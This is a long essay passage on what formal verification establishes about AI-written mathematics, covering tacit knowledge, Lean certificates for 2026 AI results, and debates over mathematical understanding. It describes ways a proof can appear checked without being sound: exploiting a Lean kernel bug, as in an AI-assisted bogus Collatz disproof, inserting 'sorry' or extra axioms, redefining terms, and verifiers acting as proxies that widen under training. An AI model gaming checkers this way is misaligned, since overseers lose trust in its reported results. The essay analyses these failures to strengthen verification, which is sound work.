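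Polanyi attributed this ability to tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) gives the example of a cyclist, who must correct a lean by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean. Learning this formula does not keep anyone upright, and good cyclists have usually never heard of it. Medical students likewise need weeks of practice before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Polanyi held that no rules can account for how people find a good idea for starting an inquiry.

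Tacit knowledge is a problem mainly when people cannot yet observe the result, because they cannot examine the reasons instead. A hidden method matters little when the result is easy to check. A cyclist's method is tacit, but anyone can see whether the cyclist falls off. A radiologist may be unable to explain a diagnosis that a biopsy then confirms.

*Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (Bradie, 1974) also argues that Polanyi claimed too much. Polanyi had revived a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*: if people know what they are looking for, they have no problem, and if they don't, they cannot expect to find it. He thought only tacit knowledge could resolve this, but Bradie replied that the puzzle can be answered without it. A sudoku player, for example, knows the rules the finished grid must obey without knowing the grid itself. But this answer applies only where people can state such rules in advance,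 and someone deciding which problem to study usually can't. Polanyi nevertheless wrote that experience showed people can make this decision fairly reliably.

### Impossible, unwritten or too late

These arguments conflate three situations that have different remedies. In some cases no specification is possible, in others nobody has written one yet, and in others an adequate test exists but its result will come too late.

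Anyone can write a formula that trades economic growth against equality, and a proof assistant can then check which policy scores best. But it may be impossible to write a formula that everyone affected has reason to accept as the standard. When people disagree about goals, they need a fair way to decide, such as a vote, and further technical work will not remove that need. Philosophers dispute how far this impossibility extends into science. In *Scientific Rationality*, Carl Hempel described Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic as an impressive attempt to state precise general criteria for appraising hypotheses, though not for appraising complex theories. Kuhn thought the search for such criteria was misguided and bound to fail.

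Simon made the best case that a missing specification may just not have been written yet. He called a problem well structured to the extent that it has certain features, the first being a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Finding a proof in formal logic has this feature, because a proof checker supplies the test. An architect designing a house starts without a definite criterion and cannot list all the possible structures and materials. But as the client and architect settle the budget, the site and the number of bedrooms, they gain tests for parts of the problem. Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. In his view, the world presents ill-structured problems, and people make them well structured by preparing them for a problem solver, which takes much of the effort.

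Simon wanted to show that AI needed no fundamentally new methods to handle ill-structured problems. By his argument, a missing specification limits what people can check, but it does not show that an AI would do the work badly. Even a detailed design does not guarantee how the built object will behave in the physical world. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, although Wright did not intend them to.

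Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses the diet advice "eat only bison and broccoli" to show that a proposal can take seconds to make and years to verify. Researchers know roughly how to test a diet, but a person deciding what to eat this month cannot wait for the result. Better early indicators would help, as would records of how an adviser's past predictions turned out.

Even the eventual outcome may not settle whether a choice was right. If the foundation funds the vaccine and it fails, that is weak evidence against the 5% estimate, since a project with a 5% chance of success fails nineteen times out of twenty. The failure also doesn't show what the faster test would have achieved. Sometimes the evidence for a theory exists only because people backed the theory before they had it. Kuhn points out that nobody would have made the improvements that eventually showed the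 accuracy of Copernicus's Sun-centred system unless Kepler or someone else had first found other reasons to prefer it.

One decision can involve all of these difficulties. The vaccine's chance of success will become clearer with time, and someone could write a better procedure for estimating it from laboratory results. But the dispute over whether a year of life for a child should count for more than a year for an elderly person is about values.

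### Partial specifications

An incomplete specification can still be useful. The architect can check a design against the building code and the budget, and the foundation can check that a trial has enough participants to detect the expected effect. Such tests eliminate bad proposals quickly and leave people more time for the rest. Wei adds that people can often make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, marking a mathematics competition takes seconds, and a good set of test cases makes a program similarly quick to check.

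Writing a formal specification requires somebody to know the answers, or at least what the right behaviour would be. For a research direction, the answers would be the results of the research, which don't exist yet, so people use proxies such as citations or reviewers' opinions. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 study of AI systems that write code, concludes that in software, too, every verifier is a proxy for what people intended, and that training an AI against the proxy widens the gap between the two. A proxy is better than nothing, but deciding how far to trust it takes judgment.

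### From judgment to calculation

Some questions that once seemed to require judgment can also now be settled by calculation. In one old puzzle, two gamblers stake equal sums on who will be first to win three rounds, but they must stop when one leads by two rounds to one and decide how to divide the money. In 1494 Luca Pacioli proposed dividing it in proportion to the rounds already won, which gives the leader two thirds. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat based the division on what could still happen. If each round is a fair toss, the leader has a one-half chance of winning the game in the next round and a one-quarter chance of losing that round but winning the deciding one, so the leader's share is three quarters. Their approach grew into probability theory, and Andrey Kolmogorov published its now standard axioms in 1933.

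Mathematics as a whole has gained from a similar change. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) attribute the field's rare ability to agree on whether an argument is valid to the near-universal acceptance of foundations that date from the early twentieth century. In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson claimed that the standard axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent, a claim that might have started a lasting feud in another field. Others pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, and Nelson withdrew the claim.

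Some of today's matters of judgment may therefore be formalized later. But formalizing a field usually leaves some judgment in place. Somebody had to decide that a fair division should depend on the gamblers' chances of winning instead of their past rounds, and Kolmogorov's axioms allow either a 3% or a 5% chance for the vaccine.

### The regress

Another objection is that the argument would also count against verified software, which depends on someone's judgment that the specification is right. If a second specification were needed to certify the first, a third would be needed to certify the second, and so on without end. Yet verified software is useful, so relying on judgment does not make a method useless.

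The objection is correct, so software and strategic advice differ only in degree. The specification for sorting a list has two clauses. Many people can read it, and it applies to every list. If it omits something, such as the order of employees with equal pay, users are likely to notice, and a programmer can add a clause. One judgment about what to specify, corrected a few times, therefore supports billions of uses.

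The foundation, by contrast, chooses once. Its probabilities and values apply to three particular projects in a particular year, and any mistake in them may come to light only after it has spent the money, if at all. A proof would also establish less for the foundation than for a sorting program. Proving a sorting program correct rules out errors across infinitely many possible lists, which testing could never do. For the influenza projects, a proof would cover only three multiplications and a comparison, and nearly everything people could reasonably dispute lies in the inputs.

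## What does "checked in Lean" establish about an AI-written theorem?

A proof should leave less to dispute in mathematics than in any other field, because the result a mathematician wants is usually a theorem, which can be stated formally. Until recently, formal proofs were rare because they took so much labour. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, AI made it practical to translate ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language, a process called autoformalization. Anthropic generated its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and one new project aims to translate all known mathematics.

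Companies often announce that Lean has checked an AI's theorem. On his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions to ask before believing such an announcement. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? His main example was a large release of mathematics by OpenAI.

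### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems and that the manuscripts concern 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and reports results on special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of computing.

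A low success rate does little harm if a checker can separate the good proofs from the bad ones. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-open problems and published Lean proofs of all ten, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). The October release was only partly formalized, and published figures for the share differ because they count different things. Buzzard's figure of around 45% covers papers with any Lean code, about 325 of the 722. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, which would be about 300 if they were also counting papers. Buzzard also counts 290 theorems with Lean code. That number is probably lower than 325 because several papers can concern the same theorem. For about 38 of the 290, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, which leaves roughly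 250 for which Lean may have checked the main claim.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Lean would have caught the mistake, since a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the one before it. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics.

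Papers in the release also depend on one another. One settles whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, and its 62-page argument uses two other new results from the release. An ordinary paper can cite such results without proving them, but a complete Lean proof has to include or import a proof of everything it uses, down to the axioms. An error in a cited result therefore cannot go unnoticed in the same way.

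### Matching the statement

Buzzard's example of a mismatch is a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. It still compiles because it is well formed, but no proof of it will compile.

A misstatement of this kind is fairly harmless, since anyone who tries to prove it will fail. Accidentally weakening a theorem is worse. Suppose somebody wrote a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that applied only when n is a multiple of 4. Fermat proved that case, so Lean would accept a short proof, and a hurried reader could mistake it for a proof of the whole theorem.

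A reader could make a similar mistake with OpenAI's paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960. The paper presents a proof of the conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Anybody who heard only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would probably think that Lean had checked the proof of the full conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself and stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code covered more. He suspects that the company published while some formalizations were unfinished.

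An expert can usually spot such a gap if the statement is short. How much code the expert has to read depends on the definitions, and a very long proof can have a very short statement. Another October result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. (An AI-written proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which puts the real part of all the relevant zeros at exactly 1/2, followed in November.) The October paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which makes the statement hard to rig.

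The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, is far harder to state in Lean because Mathlib lacks several of the concepts needed. A proposed Lean version of just the statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code, according to Xena. A mistake in any of the definitions could turn the statement into a different conjecture.

The classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty for a theorem that has a proof. It lists all the finite simple groups, which are the indivisible building blocks of finite systems of symmetries. There are several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved the classification in Lean. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions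 that fix what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

The existence of a proof is evidence against only some errors in a formal statement. Suppose a typo made the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, describe some other group. The Monster would then be missing from the list in the classification of finite simple groups, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a mistake made one entry too broad, the theorem would only become easier to prove. An entry that covered "any finite simple group" would make the whole classification trivial. People therefore still have to look for errors that weaken the theorem. For the Hodge conjecture,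 the code contains only a statement, so there is no proof to provide even partial reassurance.

A small audit suggests that mismatches are common when nobody looks for them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on a website written by AI models, applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own claims. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but AI agents that compared the site's text with the Lean statements found thirteen places where the text claimed more than the files proved. They also listed twenty smaller or less certain problems for later. In most of those twenty, the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the text was about the real thing the definition was supposed to represent.

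Such a comparison is useful, and AI can do it much faster than people. But anyone who accepts an AI's judgment that a statement is faithful is again trusting an AI, which formal proof was supposed to make unnecessary. It is safer to use the AI to find mismatches, because a person can confirm each one by reading a few lines.

### Compiling the code and listing its axioms

A reader who understands the statement still has to run the code. This is routine for ordinary projects, but AI systems now write very large ones. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in an isolated environment in case it tried to delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He would not comment on the result until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few mathematicians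 could repeat that check on their own computers, so most have to rely on someone who has done it.

Lean code can compile without proving the theorem. The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, compiles as a statement with no proof. A Lean file can also contain "sorry", a placeholder that lets the author skip a step, or it can assume the hard part as a new axiom. Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms reveals both, and it also exposed the bogus proof from Trail of Bits.

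A subtler trick is to redefine a familiar word in the imported files, so that the statement on the screen looks right but means something else. The comparator tool from Lean's manual catches this by using its trusted statement file. With that file in place, software can settle Buzzard's second and third questions with almost no human help, but the person who prepared the file has already had to answer the first.

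### Bugs in the kernel

Buzzard's last question covers the case where the kernel accepts a proof it should reject. The July bug came to light on the 25th, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the bug to a missing check on one complicated kind of definition. If one part of such a definition wasn't used by the others, the kernel dropped it before checking it, so someone could put nonsense there and derive a contradiction. Lean's ordinary interface would have rejected the nonsense, but a program can bypass the interface and send a definition straight to the kernel. The developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving a simplified example.

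Nanoda did inspect that ingredient. The attack also depended on a bug in nanoda, for which a fix had come out a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

A second kernel would have stopped most of the attacks discovered that week, even though the episode seemed to support critics of independent kernels. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing complete proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that the spare doesn't work either. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in security to find several more bugs in the Lean kernel. Nanoda caught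 all of them. Selsam was looking for bugs on purpose, so these were not errors in anyone's mathematics.

Independent kernels help to the extent that they fail on different proofs. If two kernels each accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. That estimate is too optimistic because an attacker can search for a proof that defeats both, as Kumar's did, and because kernels can share mistakes. The lean4lean kernel also had the July bug because its handling of these definitions was translated from the official kernel.

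The developers' longer-term answer is to prove that a kernel is correct. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four additional kernels, including the first to be written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models produced this kernel, con-leche, under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that for any collection of theorems that con-leche accepts, set theory contains a structure in which they are all true. No structure makes a contradiction true, so con-leche cannot accept one, provided that set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, so the argument is slightly circular, although a bug in the official kernel would matter only if con-leche's proof happened to trigger it. To guard against faults in the software that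 compiles and runs con-leche, Breitner also had AI translate it into Rust, another programming language, and prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that people rushed to use the new kernel in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. That evidence is reassuring but limited. Lean's policy of treating unreviewed AI proofs as malicious adds little work when the extra checks are quick, and con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Larger projects are harder to check. One already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura acknowledges that the current way of running outside kernels does not scale to projects that large.

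When several kernels accept a proof, an undetected kernel bug is one of the less likely reasons for an AI-written theorem to mislead someone. But the kernels all check the same formal statement, so their agreement is not evidence that the statement is the intended one.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen when a suitable external force acts on the fluid, and published a Lean version at the same time.

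Mathematicians usually accept a major theorem after specialists have spent months or years reading a written argument. Here the formal proof could settle correctness before specialists had done that reading. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes Lean's new role as a time-stamp, which lets people claim a theorem before they have written it up so that others can follow it. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, held back one of his results because its Lean verification had not finished. There is a separate dispute about whether a theorem without a good explanation is worth much to mathematicians.

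In the comments on that post, a reader asked how confident people could be based on the Lean certificate alone. Another replied that bugs in Lean seem to show up only in examples built to exploit them, and that a mistake in coding the problem statement was a more likely problem. A third thought an unchecked swarm of AI agents might find such a bug.

The informal summary can mislead too. "Navier–Stokes solved" leaves out the external force. The official description of the prize problem allows one, so the theorem answers the question that was set, but it does not establish that solutions can break down without one. Only a reader who knows the difference between the two cases would notice the omission.

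### The four-sphere papers

In early December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, along with a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The conjecture says that any space that is the same as a four-dimensional sphere in a weaker sense is also the same in a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches the points of the space to the points of the sphere. In the stronger sense, the map and its inverse must also be smooth. A single map can meet the weaker condition without meeting the stronger one. For example, y = x³ is smooth and reversible, but its inverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero, where its graph has a vertical tangent. A space that is the same as a sphere only in the weaker sense is called an exotic sphere, and one four-dimensional exotic sphere is enough to refute the conjecture.

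GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) compares the formal theorem with the manuscripts. Lean accepted a proof that at least one exotic sphere exists, with only the standard axioms and no skipped steps. The manuscripts also claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres and give the exact value of a geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant. According to OpenAI's release note, the formal theorem does not cover these results.

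The arguments also differ. The lead paper uses Khovanov homology to distinguish its spheres from the standard one, while the Lean proof handles one construction by counting objects called monopoles. The lead paper could therefore contain a fatal error even though the Lean proof is correct. Its main conclusion would still hold, but a mathematician who wanted to use the Khovanov method on another problem would have no assurance that it works. Specialists have begun to examine the papers in the usual way.

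### How much is left to people

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that a Lean certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own doubts. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls that belief basically an appeal to authority. He says he knows a result only after he has studied it and become convinced. He also objects to calling problems solved on the day a company publishes its answers, before other mathematicians can examine them.

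Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check, so somebody who has compiled the code, listed the axioms and read the definitions doesn't need to trust OpenAI. Most people will do none of this, and they depend on others, especially to read the definitions. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the papers. A month later, Xena noted that people had still not tested the release systematically, although Buzzard had no reason to think that any of the tests would fail.

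Experts still have to judge whether the formal statement and its definitions are right, but this is much less work than checking the proof, which Lean does for them. For the zeta function, a specialist can study nine lines and the definitions behind them instead of refereeing 199 pages. For the classification of finite simple groups, reading the 5,600 lines of definitions is a serious job, but a far smaller one than following the proof. Experts also need to check each definition only once. After it is added to Mathlib, every later theorem can use it, so statements that now need thousands of lines should become shorter. But new areas of mathematics will keep producing definitions that nobody has reviewed, and AI systems can write them faster than experts can read them.

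## What is mathematical research worth beyond correct proofs?

AI now writes formal proofs far faster than most mathematicians expected. In 2024 Buzzard launched a community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which he and others expected to take years. Anthropic's Claude formalized the theorem in 11 days in 2026, and by November the company needed only 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Now that AI can produce correct proofs this quickly, mathematicians have had to say what else they want from research and ask whether AI could supply that too.

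### A theorem nobody doubted

Dozens of Claude agents worked on the Fermat project, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. At first they lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a shared platform with a map of which theorems depended on which, so each agent could see what to prove next. The finished proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The only mathematical guidance people gave was an occasional instruction about which part to do first.

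About six weeks after the announcement, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) said that this code probably has little lasting value. Mathematicians had accepted Wiles's proof for three decades, so a Lean certificate barely raised their confidence in the theorem. Any further value has to come from people using the code to generalize results, connect different fields or find better definitions. Buzzard is continuing his own formalization, which follows a more modern proof.

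In September he had told Anthropic that AI formalizations were now "robust enough to be built upon", because this one had many layers. The two assessments are compatible. Claude's agents built each layer on the one below, but they all worked towards the same theorem, so a mathematician with a different goal may find little to reuse.

In an earlier and clearer case, a team was formalizing Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions when, in February 2026, the company Math, Inc. stepped in with AI-generated code. The team tried to clean up the code for the eight-dimensional result, found this more trouble than it was worth, and threw the code away. They still used plenty of help from AI when they started again, so their objection was to the quality of the code rather than to AI authorship.

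A certificate is worth more when people doubt the proof. Avigad and colleagues accept that it mattered for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, because the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired one grew to more than 500 pages. A formal verification settled the matter in November 2026. Quanta Magazine also reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. All were minor and correctable, which suggests that mathematicians had been right to trust the main result.

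### What a good definition does

Mathlib's treatment of the real numbers shows that people want a formal library whose proofs don't depend on how its objects are constructed. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) explains that Mathlib constructs each real number from sequences of fractions that close in on it. Outside a few files, proofs use only general properties of the real numbers, such as the rules of arithmetic, so someone could replace the construction without disturbing the thousands of theorems that rely on those properties. If those proofs used details of the construction instead, changing it could break them all.

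In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) tested whether AI writes definitions of this quality. They chose Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level theorem that certain algebraic measurements of a space are zero above the space's dimension. They wrote the Lean statement by hand and gave Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. After nine active days, the agent had a complete formal proof of about 5,000 lines, a result they call remarkable. One of them, a Mathlib expert, then reviewed the code as a possible contribution to a library.

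The reviewer thought only one of the agent's 62 definitions was done properly. It extended Mathlib's construction for open sets to closed sets, and the agent had probably copied the existing pattern. One of the poor definitions just renamed the condition "n is less than the dimension of X". This is mathematically harmless, but Lean's automatic tools match facts by how they are written, so the new name can stop them from working. Another definition covered only one kind of algebraic object, although the idea applies to many. Anyone who needed the general version would have to write it, prove that the two versions agree where they overlap, and transfer each theorem, which can be harder than starting again.

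AI agents worked through a checklist of the reviewer's comments for about two weeks. They reliably made specific changes, such as renaming a file or removing an unnecessary condition from a theorem, but the definitions did not noticeably improve. When the reviewer asked for a small set of basic results about cohomology, the theorem's central concept, the agent added a new result whenever a later proof needed one and ended up with a file of almost 800 lines. It did much better with a simpler concept, the dimension of a space. Ilin and Nugent attribute the difference to the type of request. An agent can tell when an old name no longer appears anywhere, but how good a definition is depends on its later uses, most of which nobody has thought of yet.

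This was a single project with one reviewer, who was also an author, and the models date from the spring of 2026. Asher and Pellegrino's evidence is broader but less direct. They compared four AI-generated libraries with Mathlib and two other libraries in which people review every contribution. In the AI-generated libraries, between 14% and 37% of the contents were marked private, which prevents other files from using them, compared with 1% to 4% in the human-reviewed libraries. The AI-generated libraries also had more facts established inside a single proof, where nothing else can refer to them, with 0.81 to 3.22 per theorem compared with 0.21 to 0.64.

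The libraries' different purposes may explain part of the gap. Mathlib's community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs, written and reviewed by people, which contain 0.89 such facts per theorem. People who want only one result apparently write proofs somewhat like an AI's. But only 3.3% of the archive's contents are marked private, so purpose does not explain the difference in how much is marked private. Asher and Pellegrino leave open whether any of these statistics measure what a reviewer would call quality.

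Some researchers already divide the work accordingly. For *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (2026), which concerns a technique from combinatorics, people wrote the basic definitions and proved them adequate. Claude Code then formalized a later group of results by itself. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, while the human author chose the questions and checked the main definitions.

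### Theorems as currency

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes a profession in which definitions earn mathematicians no credit, explaining other people's work counts against them, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

David Bessis, who left mathematics to found a machine-learning company, uses his own career as an example. He worked out a new conceptual framework for a specialized branch of algebra in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. Finding the right definitions was the hard part, and after that the main theorem took only a few pages. He then used one of the definitions to solve a well-known problem, which permanently raised his standing. He calls the David Bessis who solved the problem a "social parasite" of the one who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

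The geometer William Thurston had criticized the same system of credit in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He argued that mathematicians' real aim is to help people understand mathematics. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a massive computation. Their proof was controversial, but Thurston thought few of the critics doubted the theorem. They wanted to understand why it was true, and a long computation didn't help them do that.

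In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists applied this view to AI. Their declaration, published by Tao (2026) as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. When only people solved famous problems, a solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas, sometimes for decades, until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that large numbers of AI solutions, announced hastily and without careful explanation, will break this process. More than 7,000 people endorsed the declaration within five days.

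In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities and journals have always rewarded people for producing papers. He thinks it would be strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being good at producing papers.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign the letter. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who work on problems in order to understand. Gowers did not want to tell the problem-solvers, among whom he includes himself, that their temperament is wrong.

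He does agree that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61, the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are both 6. He found that repeating this process with nth powers always leads to a constant, n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He made no progress on the theorem, but when a teacher later covered such sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. Reading a finished proof, however clear, would not have given him that experience.

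Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, he argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before, as they moved from geometric constructions to algebra and then to computer-assisted proofs. They also routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood. He compares difficult mathematics to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and can now be done by anyone with a phone. The comparison works better for people who only need the answer than for those who want to invent the next method, because inventors need to know how the existing methods work.

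### An unreadable proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's October release was a good test of these positions. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that finding even a good approximate answer is intractable for many optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career working towards a proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent Aaronson, her husband, on the night of the release. The proof had a Lean certificate, but she found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it did not justify its use of earlier work. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for a precise statement about one central component, it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper.

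The certificate had some value for her because it vindicated her belief in a conjecture that many colleagues had doubted, but it gave her little she could use. She still thinks a more natural construction may lead to another proof, and she expects to learn a lot from this one.

Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He has no doubt that uses would follow if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas, and sees this as another reason to keep human understanding central. But he adds that this argument fails if people are content to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. That exception doesn't matter to someone who values understanding for its own sake, as Thurston did, but anyone who values it for its results has to ask whether AI could produce them without human readers.

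### Valuable errors

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), the philosopher James Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson go further and argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to do what mathematicians want from it. They call a proof correct if somebody could translate it into a formal system.

Correctness is not sufficient, because a correct proof may establish something trivial, concern structures with no connection to the rest of mathematics, or be impossible for anyone to follow. In 1999, Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could rule on the truth of any mathematical statement. He thought it would doom mathematics, because mathematicians invent most of their methods while searching for proofs. That seems too pessimistic, since Moshkovitz knows the answer to her question and still wants a better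 proof. But an oracle would remove the fame and career rewards that now lead many people to search.

They argue that correctness is not necessary by pointing to fruitful errors. In the 1890s Henri Poincaré founded algebraic topology, the use of algebra to study shapes, in a paper full of mistakes. For example, he falsely claimed that any three-dimensional space with the same homology (an algebraic way of counting holes) as a sphere must be a sphere. The mistake led him to discover a counterexample and then to formulate the Poincaré conjecture, which adds a further condition. Work on that conjecture and its generalizations has led to several Fields Medals.

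Weatherall and Wolfson concede that an incorrect argument justifies nothing by itself, but they think the value lies in the whole process of proposing, criticizing and repairing arguments. The example doesn't count against proof checkers, because Poincaré's error became fruitful after he recognized it, and a checker might have shown him the gap sooner. But rejecting the proof would not have supplied the counterexample or the better conjecture. A mathematician who discarded every argument that failed to compile could miss such discoveries.

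### Are AI's results mostly counterexamples?

Much of this debate assumes that AI is good at settling questions and poor at producing ideas. One version of that view holds that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A single counterexample can refute a general claim without much theory. For instance, trying n = 40 is enough to refute the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, because the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41. An AI that could search through enormous numbers of candidates might solve many famous problems this way without deep insight.

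The results of 2026 do not support this. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. Most of the others are general proofs. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

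The 21% figure classifies answers rather than methods, though, and a counterexample may need new theory even if a proof of a general statement may only combine known techniques. For example, anyone who offers an exotic sphere as a counterexample must also prove that it is exotic, which is the difficult part. OpenAI also gave its model the open problems to work on, so the count is weak evidence about whether AI can develop a theory or ask a good question.

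In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he found his favourite technique in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that he thought could not be further apart. The technique replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in moving systems. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. The technique came from a person, but Sauer also does some of his best work by applying a known technique where nobody expected it. The Unique Games proof appears to do more than reuse known techniques. Moshkovitz wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is a new mathematical object even if she does not find it natural.

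### Beyond AI or beyond certification

People who say that AI cannot replace mathematicians often conflate the claim that AI cannot produce good definitions, theories or explanations with the claim that no checker can certify them. The second claim could remain true even if the first became false.

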